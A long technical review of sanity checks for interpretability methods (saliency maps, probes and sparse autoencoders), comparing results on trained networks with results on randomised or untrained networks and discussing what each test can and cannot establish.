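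Test results also depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested four methods on three systems that locate objects in photographs. The results differed more between the systems than between the methods. One of the systems, EfficientDet-D0, has no ReLU units, so guided backpropagation reduces to the ordinary gradient and its maps change when the weights do. In Faster R-CNN, maps from the randomised network had a checkerboard pattern, which raised the SSIM score even as the pattern shifted across the image.

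Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, compared images with text. On Inception, they calculated integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input. Without it, the maps looked random after the researchers had randomised three layers, and the SSIM score was almost half as high as with it. On BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether film reviews were positive, both versions changed quickly. A word enters the model as a long list of numbers, and the method adds up the scores for all of them, so the multiplication's effect largely cancels out.

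Their results also depended on the measure and on how they drew the random weights. For the same images, SSIM showed lasting similarity while signed rank correlation dropped to zero after the first layer. Their random weights made the network's output change erratically with its input. This makes gradients noisy and the averages in integrated gradients inaccurate, so a map may change partly because the calculation has become unreliable.

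### Can the test rank methods?

Many researchers not only checked whether the maps changed at all, but also considered a method better the more its maps changed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) give two reasons against judging methods this way in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*.

One is that noise gets the best score. They prove that the expected SSIM between two maps is lowest when the maps are uncorrelated, as long as negative correlation is excluded. A method that drew a new random picture each time would therefore beat every real method. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which may partly explain their good scores.

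The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves much of the computation intact. The lower layers still respond strongly to some parts of the image and weakly to others, and strong activations tend to dominate the output whatever the later weights are. For example, two equally large groups of units, one ten times as active as the other, might connect to a new unit with random weights. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, a theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that the weak group's contribution is larger at most about 3% of the time. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals. An accurate map should then remain similar too, so a method could score better on the test only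 by being less accurate.

They compared the rankings with an occlusion test, which involves blurring the regions a map marks as most important, one after another, and recording how quickly the class score falls. On three networks, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the reverse of the order under randomisation.

Occlusion also has weaknesses, since blurring patches creates images unlike any in the training data. Guided backpropagation might do well just because it traces outlines, and blurring the main object's outline would hurt any competent classifier's performance. Running the same test on an edge detector would show how much of the result depends on the particular network. Either way, the disagreement supports Binder and colleagues' advice to use randomisation only to check whether a map changes at all.

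Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test so it could rank methods. Their first version randomises the network's layers from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image to remove noise before the comparison. With these changes, the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

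The second version compares the entropy of the maps rather than their individual pixels. It sorts a map's values into bins and calculates ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of values in bin i. Entropy is high when the values spread evenly over many bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy after all the weights have been randomised, on the reasoning that a random network should yield a less informative map. This avoids rewarding dissimilar noise, but entropy ignores where the values are. If randomisation moved the highlighted area from the cat to the wall without changing the map's mix of values, the score would be zero, the same as if the map had not changed.

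Hedström and colleagues included random maps as a baseline, and in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad or another established method ranked slightly below these maps. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, contrary to the original study. Hedström and colleagues also measured how consistently each test behaves under small and large disturbances, on a scale up to 1. Averaged over their 16 settings, the original test scored 0.61, the first repair 0.62 and the second 0.65. The gains are small, and none of the tests is reliable enough to settle a close ranking. The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree when the weights did, so all ten methods pass the simple yes-or-no test.

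### Present practice

Many papers still run the original test as a routine check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier with built-in saliency maps. After randomisation, its maps correlated only weakly with the originals, and the paper takes this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. That inference is too strong, because a map of pure noise would have given the same result.

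Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, made a more careful comparison. GNN-VIEW is a tool for inspecting weather and ocean models, and it uses integrated gradients to show which inputs influenced a forecast. The researchers examined a weather model's forecasts for Hurricane Laura in 2020, as well as 50 forecasts chosen at random and 50 with especially large errors. They randomised all the weights at once, with five different random draws, and made four comparisons:

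- the trained model's map with the randomised models' maps;
- the randomised models' maps with each other;
- the trained model's map with the input;
- the randomised models' maps with the input.

The second comparison adds a baseline that the original test lacked, which is how much the maps from randomised models resemble each other. These models share an architecture and an input, so their maps are similar to some extent without any training. If training made no difference to the maps, the trained model's map would resemble the random ones about as much as they resemble each other. It resembled them less, both in the hurricane forecasts and across the two larger sets. The maps also had almost no spatial correlation with the input, so the method was not simply reproducing it. Gradient times input did about as well.

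Most of the input's roughly 4.8 million entries have almost no influence on the forecast at a single place. These entries would inflate a rank correlation, much as black pixels do for digits, so Lucatelli and colleagues used ordinary (Pearson) correlation instead.

Five random models are a small sample. Even if the trained model were just another random draw, its map would have a one-in-six chance of being the one that differs most from the others. Adding forecasts does not remove this limit, because they all come from the same six models, but a large and consistent gap is more convincing than the one-in-six figure suggests.

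When they added up the integrated gradients scores for each input variable, the ranking partly followed the size of the inputs, so a variable might have ranked high merely because its values were large. To check this, they set each of the 166 input fields (one variable, such as temperature at a given height, at one time) to its average in turn and measured how much the forecast changed. The changes matched the integrated gradients ranking better than they matched the size of the inputs. Removing individual entries in the order given by the map also changed the forecast more than removing them at random or by size.

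### What a pass or a fail establishes

A saliency map that looks the same for trained and randomised networks is not evidence of what the network learned. This conclusion applies only to the kind of image, the network and the way of reading the map that the researchers tested. Applying it to the whole method requires more evidence, as the espresso and baboon images showed for guided backpropagation.

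Passing a randomisation test shows only that the weights make some difference to the map. Removal tests check whether the highlighted inputs drive the output, by removing inputs in the order the map ranks them. Random noise passes a randomisation test but does no better than chance in a removal test. An edge detector may do well in a removal test even though its output stays exactly the same when the network's weights change. A method that passes both tests, as integrated gradients did on the weather model, is therefore doing something that neither noise nor edge detection could do.

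## What does a probe show if it also works on an untrained network?

A probe is a small classifier used to test whether a property, such as the tense of a sentence or the location of a city, is represented inside a network. Researchers run the network on labelled examples, record its activations at one layer, and train the classifier to predict the labels from those activations. The network's weights stay fixed. If the classifier also does well on new examples, researchers often conclude that the network has learned to represent the property.

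The simplest probe is linear. It scores each possible label with a weighted sum of the activations and picks the label with the highest score. Other probes have one or two hidden layers, so they can combine activations in more complicated ways.

A probe can succeed even if the network hasn't learned the property, because the probe may learn the task itself from the labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes a probe that learns to answer "verb" whenever it sees the vector for "walk". Such a probe only has to recognise the word, so it could succeed even if the network were random.

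The information may also have already been in the input. A language model first replaces each token (a word or piece of a word) with its embedding. If the embeddings already separate past from present tense, random layers will scramble this information but rarely destroy it.

### Early results with untrained networks

In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (2018), Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues trained probes for ten sentence properties, using 100,000 training sentences for each. The networks they probed included LSTMs, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. All the networks took as input word vectors already trained on large amounts of text. The table shows the accuracy of probes on one LSTM before and after training, and on a plain average of the word vectors.

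| Property | Average of word vectors | Untrained LSTM | LSTM trained to translate into German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1% | 89.2% | 90.5% |
| Singular or plural subject | 82.1% | 85.8% | 90.9% |
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 91.6% | 88.8% | 56.0% |
| Whether someone has swapped one word for another | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.4% |

Guessing would score 50% on every task except the third. The probe for tense could not rely on memorised verbs, because no main verb form appeared in both the training and the test sentences. But word vectors record tense, and in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb had the same tense as most of the sentence's verbs. The swapped-word task is harder to explain, since averaging the word vectors barely beats guessing. Conneau and colleagues attribute the untrained network's success to its architecture. Training added almost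 nothing on the swapped-word task, and it made the sentence's words much harder to recover.

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) randomized their untrained LSTM's word vectors as well as its weights, so nothing in it came from training. Some probes predicted parts of speech (45 tags), and others predicted supertags, 1,327 finer labels for how a word combines with its neighbours. They also varied how many labelled sentences the probes learned from. The table gives the accuracy for the best layer of each network and for a baseline that uses no network and always picks a word's most common tag.

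| Task | Share of training sentences | Most common tag | Untrained network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 100% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Parts of speech | 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Parts of speech | 1% | 81.8% | 79.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

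Probes on the untrained network did almost as well as probes on the trained ones when they were trained on all the sentences, but fell below the baseline when they were trained on only 1% of them. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained network's activations preserve the identity of neighbouring words, and that a probe with enough examples memorises which combinations of words go with which tags. To check, they trained probes to identify the word a few positions away. Probes on the untrained network did this better than probes on any of the trained ones, which supports their explanation.

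### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. In a control task, each word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Run" is a noun in "a long run" and a verb in "they run", but in the control task it might be an adjective in both. The tags don't depend on grammar, so the probe has to identify each word and remember its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

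They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018 built from LSTMs, and on an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
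| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained LSTM | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The three probes on ELMo's first layer are almost equally accurate on real tags. But the largest one is nearly as accurate on random tags, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy on real ones. Cutting its hidden units from 1,000 to 10 removes much of its capacity to memorise and lowers its accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points.

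The last two rows compare a trained network with an untrained one. The probe on ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than the probe on the untrained network, but 10.8 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on ELMo relies less on recognising words and more on something ELMo has learned. Their inference is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the higher selectivity comes almost entirely from a lower score on random tags. Their other task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, gives more direct evidence. The simplest probe scored 89.7% on ELMo's first layer and 79.9% on the untrained network.

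Control tasks rely on the assumption that only the probe can supply the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its method learns a prompt for the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which made it the least selective method in the comparison. Low selectivity is meant to indicate that a probe has learned the task itself, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. A random tag depends only on the word, and activations carry information about the word, so a good score on random tags need not come from the probe alone.

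Researchers still use control tasks, and Barez and colleagues present them as the standard baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to two recent language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Transplants of early activations succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. All 50 probes tested on the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 on LLaMA and 0.263 on Qwen.

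### Information and the effort to extract it

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the distinction between a probe that learns the task and a network that encodes it. A network calculates its activations from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about grammar than the sentence does, and they contain just as much if no two sentences produce the same activations. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain.

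The same reasoning applies to a random network, which almost never gives two sentences exactly the same activations. If "the network contains the information" means only that different sentences get different activations, it is true of nearly every network, and we learn nothing about training from it.

Pimentel and colleagues therefore measure a gain, which is how much more information the activations provide about a label than the word alone does. The gain is H(T | word) − H(T | activations), where H is the uncertainty that remains about the label T. They estimated it for BERT in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT's activations provided more information than the word alone in only five of the languages. For grammatical relations between words, they did so in all eleven, but by at most 12%. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe for parts of speech is a weak test of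 what a network has learned about context.

What does differ between networks is how easily a probe can extract the information. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this in bits. Suppose two people both have the activations, and one must send the labels to the other. The sender can transmit a trained probe, then use its predictions to shorten the message. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a label with a probability of 1/8 costs three. The total is

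description length = bits for the probe − Σ log₂ p(label | activations).

A probe that has memorised thousands of words takes many bits to send, even if its predictions are accurate. On ELMo's first layer, a large probe scored 97.5% on real parts of speech and 91.9% on random tags, but the real tags took 85,000 bits and the random ones 470,000. On ELMo's input layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real tags still took fewer bits (163,000 against 267,000). Counting bits therefore revealed regularity that selectivity would not have shown.

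### Three tests against 100 randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on trained networks with the same probes on randomised ones, in three experiments that each use 100 randomised networks. A layer passes if its probe does better than nearly all the probes on the same layer of the randomised networks.

In the first experiment, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe at every layer to tell positive sentences from negative ones. They trained each probe on nine tenths of the sentences and tested it on the rest, rotating the held-out tenth until they had tested every sentence. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but none of their results was statistically distinguishable from those of probes on the randomised networks.

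Randomised networks can do well here because sentiment depends largely on which words appear. Even if every word has a random vector, the average over a sentence still roughly reflects which words it contains and how often. A probe can learn from the labels that the vector for "awful" goes with negative reviews. Correcting for the number of tests, as the brain imaging researchers did with the salmon, would not remove this result, because the probe does predict sentiment better than chance without relying on anything BERT learned.

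BERT's layers may still add something. BERT's advantage over the randomised networks grew in the later layers, and a test with more sentences might detect it.

The second experiment used 500 sentences and trained one probe per layer to predict each word's part of speech. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, and only those layers beat the randomised networks. They did so by a much smaller margin than they beat a baseline that always picks the most common tag. According to the paper, this does not show that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, since the token embeddings already provide much of it and it survives random layers.

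The third experiment tests a more ambitious claim, that language models contain a map of the world. The researchers fed place names to Pythia-160m, a small language model, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average location. This time they randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, so the comparison isolates what training the layers adds.

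The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Names from one region often share spellings, and training may place tokens from similar texts close together, so the embeddings contain some geographic information before the first layer. Passing them through random layers lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's last layers exceeded that by about 25 standard deviations of the randomised networks' scores.

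That figure shows that the difference is not due to chance, but the difference could still be small. If the randomised networks' scores had a standard deviation of 0.002, for example, an improvement of 0.05 would be 25 standard deviations. The paper calls the improvement slight and concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what the embeddings contain. Layers that passed the embeddings along unchanged would score 0.45, so the trained layers would have to beat that score, and not just 0.38, to show this.

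### Reading the gain

The gain over the randomised networks is the relevant result in all three experiments. The gain over guessing includes not only what the trained layers contribute, but also what was already in the input and what the probe learned from its labels.

Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021), in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, defend a similar comparison of probe scores. They removed more and more weights from language models and probed the models at each stage. They argue that if the activations have the same size and the probes have the same capacity, a difference in score must come from the networks, even if the probe contributes to the score. In most cases, probe scores fell as the models became worse at predicting words. The scores fell more slowly for parts of speech than for larger grammatical units.

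However, the gain also depends on how much data the probe is trained on. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, the gain for parts of speech was 3.2 points with all the probe's training sentences and 15.3 points with 1% of them. A researcher who reported only the first figure could easily conclude that training the network hardly mattered. Reporting the gain for several amounts of data, or in bits, avoids this mistake.

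A trained network can therefore contain all the information being probed for even if the probe does only slightly better on it than on an untrained network. The words alone may determine most answers, or the probe may have had enough examples to make up for what the untrained network lacked. In either case, the probe provides little evidence that training put the information there.

### Present but not used

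Even a large gain does not show that the network uses the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained LSTMs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks on only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it could not help with the task. They trained other networks on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs.

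Probes then recovered tense equally well from both. For one type of network, accuracy was 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after training on ordinary ones. Much of this accuracy came from pretrained word vectors. When training started from random word vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

They also built an artificial task in which the network had to check whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. Probes could still detect the c well above chance, although less well in smaller networks, which have less room for irrelevant information.

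Comparing a trained network with a randomised one cannot show whether the trained network uses a property, because training can preserve or even strengthen information that has no effect on the output. Pythia's R² for locations, for instance, does not show whether the model uses those locations to answer questions about geography. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. Ravichander and colleagues point out that if a model performs just as well after researchers suppress a property, it did not need that property. A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because suppressing a property such as tense may also damage other information in the same activations.

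## Do sparse autoencoders find meaningful features in random networks?

Unlike a probe, which can only find properties that a researcher has already thought of and labelled, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to express a model's activations as sums of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers call these items features and hope each one stands for a concept the model uses, such as legal terminology or DNA sequences. A dictionary often has tens of thousands of features, too many for people to inspect, so researchers usually have a language model describe and score them. Several groups have checked whether these scores fall when the model, or part of the autoencoder, is random.

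### How an autoencoder learns its features

The encoder takes an activation vector x and calculates how active each feature is, with most features at zero. The decoder has a direction in activation space for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's activity zⱼ and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂. In the standard version, training adjusts both parts to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|.

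The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises feature activity, which keeps most features at zero. TopK autoencoders instead keep a fixed number of the most active features and set the rest to zero. The usual measure of reconstruction quality is explained variance, which, like R², is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average.

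Researchers expect the features to be meaningful because of the superposition hypothesis, although nothing in the formula refers to meaning. According to this hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. If that is right, a dictionary that rebuilds the activations from a few directions may recover the directions the model uses.

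### Automatic scoring

To score a feature, a language model first reads passages in which the feature was highly active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description. A language model then receives the description and a new set of passages, and predicts which of them activate the feature, a task called detection. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, uses 14 passages per feature, ten of them random. Since most features are inactive in most text, a model that always predicted "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time.

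Another version, fuzzing, marks some tokens in every passage, and the task is to identify the passages where the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Both versions test whether a description predicts when a feature is active, not whether the model uses the feature or whether training created it.

### The same scores on random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each model.

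| Version | Weights inside the model | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | trained |
| Re-randomised throughout | random, as above | random, as above |
| Step 0 | values from before training | values from before training |
| Control | trained | new random numbers every time a token occurs |

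For each autoencoder, they scored 100 randomly chosen features by fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. On the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Scoring by detection gave similar results. The trained and randomised versions were also much closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control.

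The step-0 models differed more from the trained models than the re-randomised ones did. Heap and colleagues suggest that this happens because training changes the size of the weights, and re-randomising keeps the trained size. A researcher who compared trained models only with step-0 models could therefore mistake a difference in weight size for something the model had learned.

The description score also seems insensitive to how well a dictionary reconstructs the activations. On Pythia-1b, a very small dictionary with four active features at a time reconstructed them clearly worse than the usual one, but its features scored about as well.

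### How abstract is a feature?

Heap and colleagues expected the features themselves to differ, so they measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over tokens. They took the passages in which a feature was most active, added up its activity for each token, and calculated the entropy of the tokens' shares of the total. The entropy is zero for a feature that responds only to "trainers" and three bits for one that responds equally to eight tokens.

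In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. High entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction, because the control also had high entropy throughout, and its features responded to no token consistently. The trained model differed in that some of its features responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. In the randomised models, the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its description usually was.

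Entropy is a rough measure of abstraction. A feature that responds to "bank" only in financial text would have zero entropy, as would one that responds to "bank" everywhere, although the first requires the model to use context. Heap and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

### Why random models have describable features

Each position in a text contains one token out of tens of thousands, so the input is already sparse, and token identity survives random layers, as the probing experiments found. A short calculation shows why an autoencoder can still find it. Suppose an activation is x = Dz + noise, where z is a sparse list of features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

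Wx = (WD)z + W·noise.

The same sparse list z still describes the result, but with new directions WD, which an autoencoder can learn as easily as the old ones.

Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, so Heap and colleagues also tested a small random network with ReLU units. They fed it artificial data made from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and, for comparison, Gaussian noise. When given these inputs directly, an autoencoder could reconstruct the structured data with much sparser activity than the noise. The difference was much smaller when it was given the network's outputs, because these were fairly sparse whatever the input. Random layers may therefore add sparsity as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in random transformers.

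But sparsity alone does not make a feature easy to describe. A description can work only if the feature's activity is consistently related to the text. The control removes that relationship, which would explain its low scores.

Heap and colleagues' examples fit this explanation. They show nine features from the three randomised versions of the largest model, and in the top passages each feature responds to a single token, such as "papers", "small" or "Fest". A description of such a feature can be correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude that training created the feature. Some descriptions also make a feature sound more abstract than it is. One feature responded to "Stark" in all three of its top passages, including one about Tony Stark, but the language model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

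### Scores based on labelled concepts

Karvonen and colleagues made their own comparison, using layer 10 of Pythia-1B before and after training. They trained dictionaries of about 16,000 features on each version and included three tests that rely on labelled concepts:

- Sparse probing picks the feature, or the few features, whose activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, and trains a probe on those alone.
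- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as profession and gender. It switches off the features most closely tied to gender and measures how much better the classifier then identifies professions.
- Targeted probe perturbation switches off the features most relevant to one class, such as dentists, and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse.

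The trained model did much better on the first two tests. On the random model, the autoencoder's features were about as useful as individual raw activations, or less useful. The trained model did only slightly better on automatic descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues used detection instead of fuzzing, and they suggest that this is why they found a difference and Heap and colleagues did not. That can be only part of the explanation, because Heap and colleagues also found similar detection scores for trained and random models.

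Part of the gap in sparse probing comes from the models rather than the autoencoders. A probe on the full activations, without any autoencoder, was 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one. The autoencoder trained on the random model therefore started with activations that contained less information a probe could use.

Scores on targeted probe perturbation were higher for the random model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the test measures changes in accuracy and the classifiers on the random model start from a lower accuracy. Chanin (2026) gives a further reason to discount the result in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which found that scores on this test can fall as an autoencoder trains for longer. When the test switched off ten features at a time on artificial data, its scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with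 how closely the dictionary matched the data's known features.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made part of the autoencoder random. They began with artificial data, for which they knew the true features. These were 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and each data point was built from about 20 of them. They trained four types of autoencoder on this data, each with 3,200 features of which about 20 were active at a time. They counted a true feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

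| Data | Autoencoder | Explained variance | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features equally common | TopK | – | 99.9% |
| All features equally common | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 0.67 | almost none (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK) |
| Some features much more common | TopK | about 0.71 | 43% |
| Some features much more common | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 0.71 | 7–9% |

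An autoencoder can thus reconstruct data fairly well without finding the directions that generated it. In the second, more realistic kind of data, the autoencoders recovered almost only the most common features. The setting is more crowded than a real one, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, compared with 160 in 2,304 in the experiments below. But TopK succeeded on the first kind of data, so the problem was solvable there.

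Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder keeps its random starting directions and only the encoder learns. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder keeps its random weights, so training can change only the decoder and the thresholds at which features become active. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, the decoder's directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

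The next table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs. Each dictionary has 73,728 features, about 160 of them active at a time. The editing test replaces one city's feature values with another's. After the edit, the model should, for example, place Paris in Japan but still say its language is French.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
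|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 on automatic descriptions, and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90. The frozen encoder did much worse, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

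No single baseline matches fully trained autoencoders on every score, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match them is too strong. The frozen decoder comes close on probing with one feature but not on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Guessing would score 0.5 on probing, and an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on editing because it would leave all the other facts intact. The frozen decoder's editing score exceeds 0.5 by only a quarter as much as the trained autoencoder's does.

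They repeated the comparison on another layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, for two types of autoencoder. The fully trained autoencoders were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature, and 20 of 30 for editing. With three runs each, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that the two perform equally well. On the other Gemma layer and on Llama, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so the baselines had little success to match.

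### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder has the most striking results, but it is also the least random baseline. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10^−315. But a direction can still turn partly towards a real feature. If it keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, it can reach 0.6 with a target at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The encoder can also learn freely.

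A stricter limit of 0.95 would still allow a similarity of about 0.31 with such a target. Under that limit, explained variance fell to 0.691, the probing score to 0.637 and the editing score to 0.681. The editing score thus held up fairly well under a much tighter restriction, which supports the view that a high editing score does not require the dictionary's directions to be accurately placed.

### Two comparisons, two claims

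A random model has no learned concepts, so comparing it with a trained model tests whether a score reflects what the model learned. Comparing a frozen autoencoder with a fully trained one, both applied to a trained model's activations, tests whether the score reflects how well the dictionary has learned to divide up those activations. A score can do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

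| Score | Trained model against random model | Fully trained autoencoder against frozen ones |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | similar in many settings | higher in every comparison |
| Automatic descriptions | similar or slightly higher | slightly higher than soft-frozen, much higher than frozen encoder |
| Sparse probing | clearly higher | often higher, but by modest amounts |

Explained variance depends on whether the dictionary was trained, but is little guide to whether the model has learned anything. Sparse probing accuracy depends strongly on the model's training and falls only partly when the dictionary is partly random. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy to the dictionary's size, since some of its tens of thousands of features will correlate with a concept by chance. This is again the problem of searching many candidates, although here the concept is present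 in the activations. A good probing result can therefore be sound evidence that the model represents professions, for example, but it is poor evidence that the autoencoder has found the model's own unit for them.

### Replies and newer tests

Defenders of autoencoders mostly accept these results but attribute them to how features are scored. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE ...*, one commenter points out that features for single tokens are the easiest to describe, so an average over all features hides the difference between trained and random models. The commenter also quotes an experiment that Anthropic published in 2023, on a one-layer model with random weights. Its researchers found many single-token features but could make little sense of the others, and concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone provides.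 This defence is reasonable, but it implies that a high average description score is not evidence of learned concepts.

Newer tests support the defenders' claim that the features themselves differ. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and on random versions of it. Features from the random model again received high detection scores, but they did not recur when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) measures how unevenly the directions learned by autoencoders are arranged, using a small language model and a random copy of it. The directions learned from the random copy were almost perfectly even by this measure, and those from the trained model were less even in all ten layers tested. This result comes from a single pair of models.

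Other ways of finding features can produce far fewer false positives. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in a model's dimensions, without an autoencoder. On random versions of two models with about four billion parameters, the method found none of the 175 target concepts. On a random version of Mistral 7B, it found 11, which the paper attributes to similarities between token embeddings that survive the random layers.

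*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) gives the most direct answer to the frozen baselines. It uses features to match corresponding items in different collections, such as libraries of formal mathematics. The researchers decided in advance what would count as a win, then replaced the trained encoder with a random one that had the same sparsity and the same number of features (131,072). The trained autoencoder was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. On formal mathematics, it led by 0.10 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 means the correct match always comes first. The random dictionary did worse than the model's plain activations on every task, so a large, sparse dictionary did not help on these tasks without training.

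## Do circuit searches and causal tests succeed on networks that lack the mechanism?

Circuit searches and causal tests might succeed even on a network that lacks the mechanism, because researchers can search a great many masks, directions and mathematical maps for a change to the activations that has the predicted effect on the output. Because they test this effect, these methods still seem safer than probes, which can find information that a network never uses.

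### Masks learned on BERT

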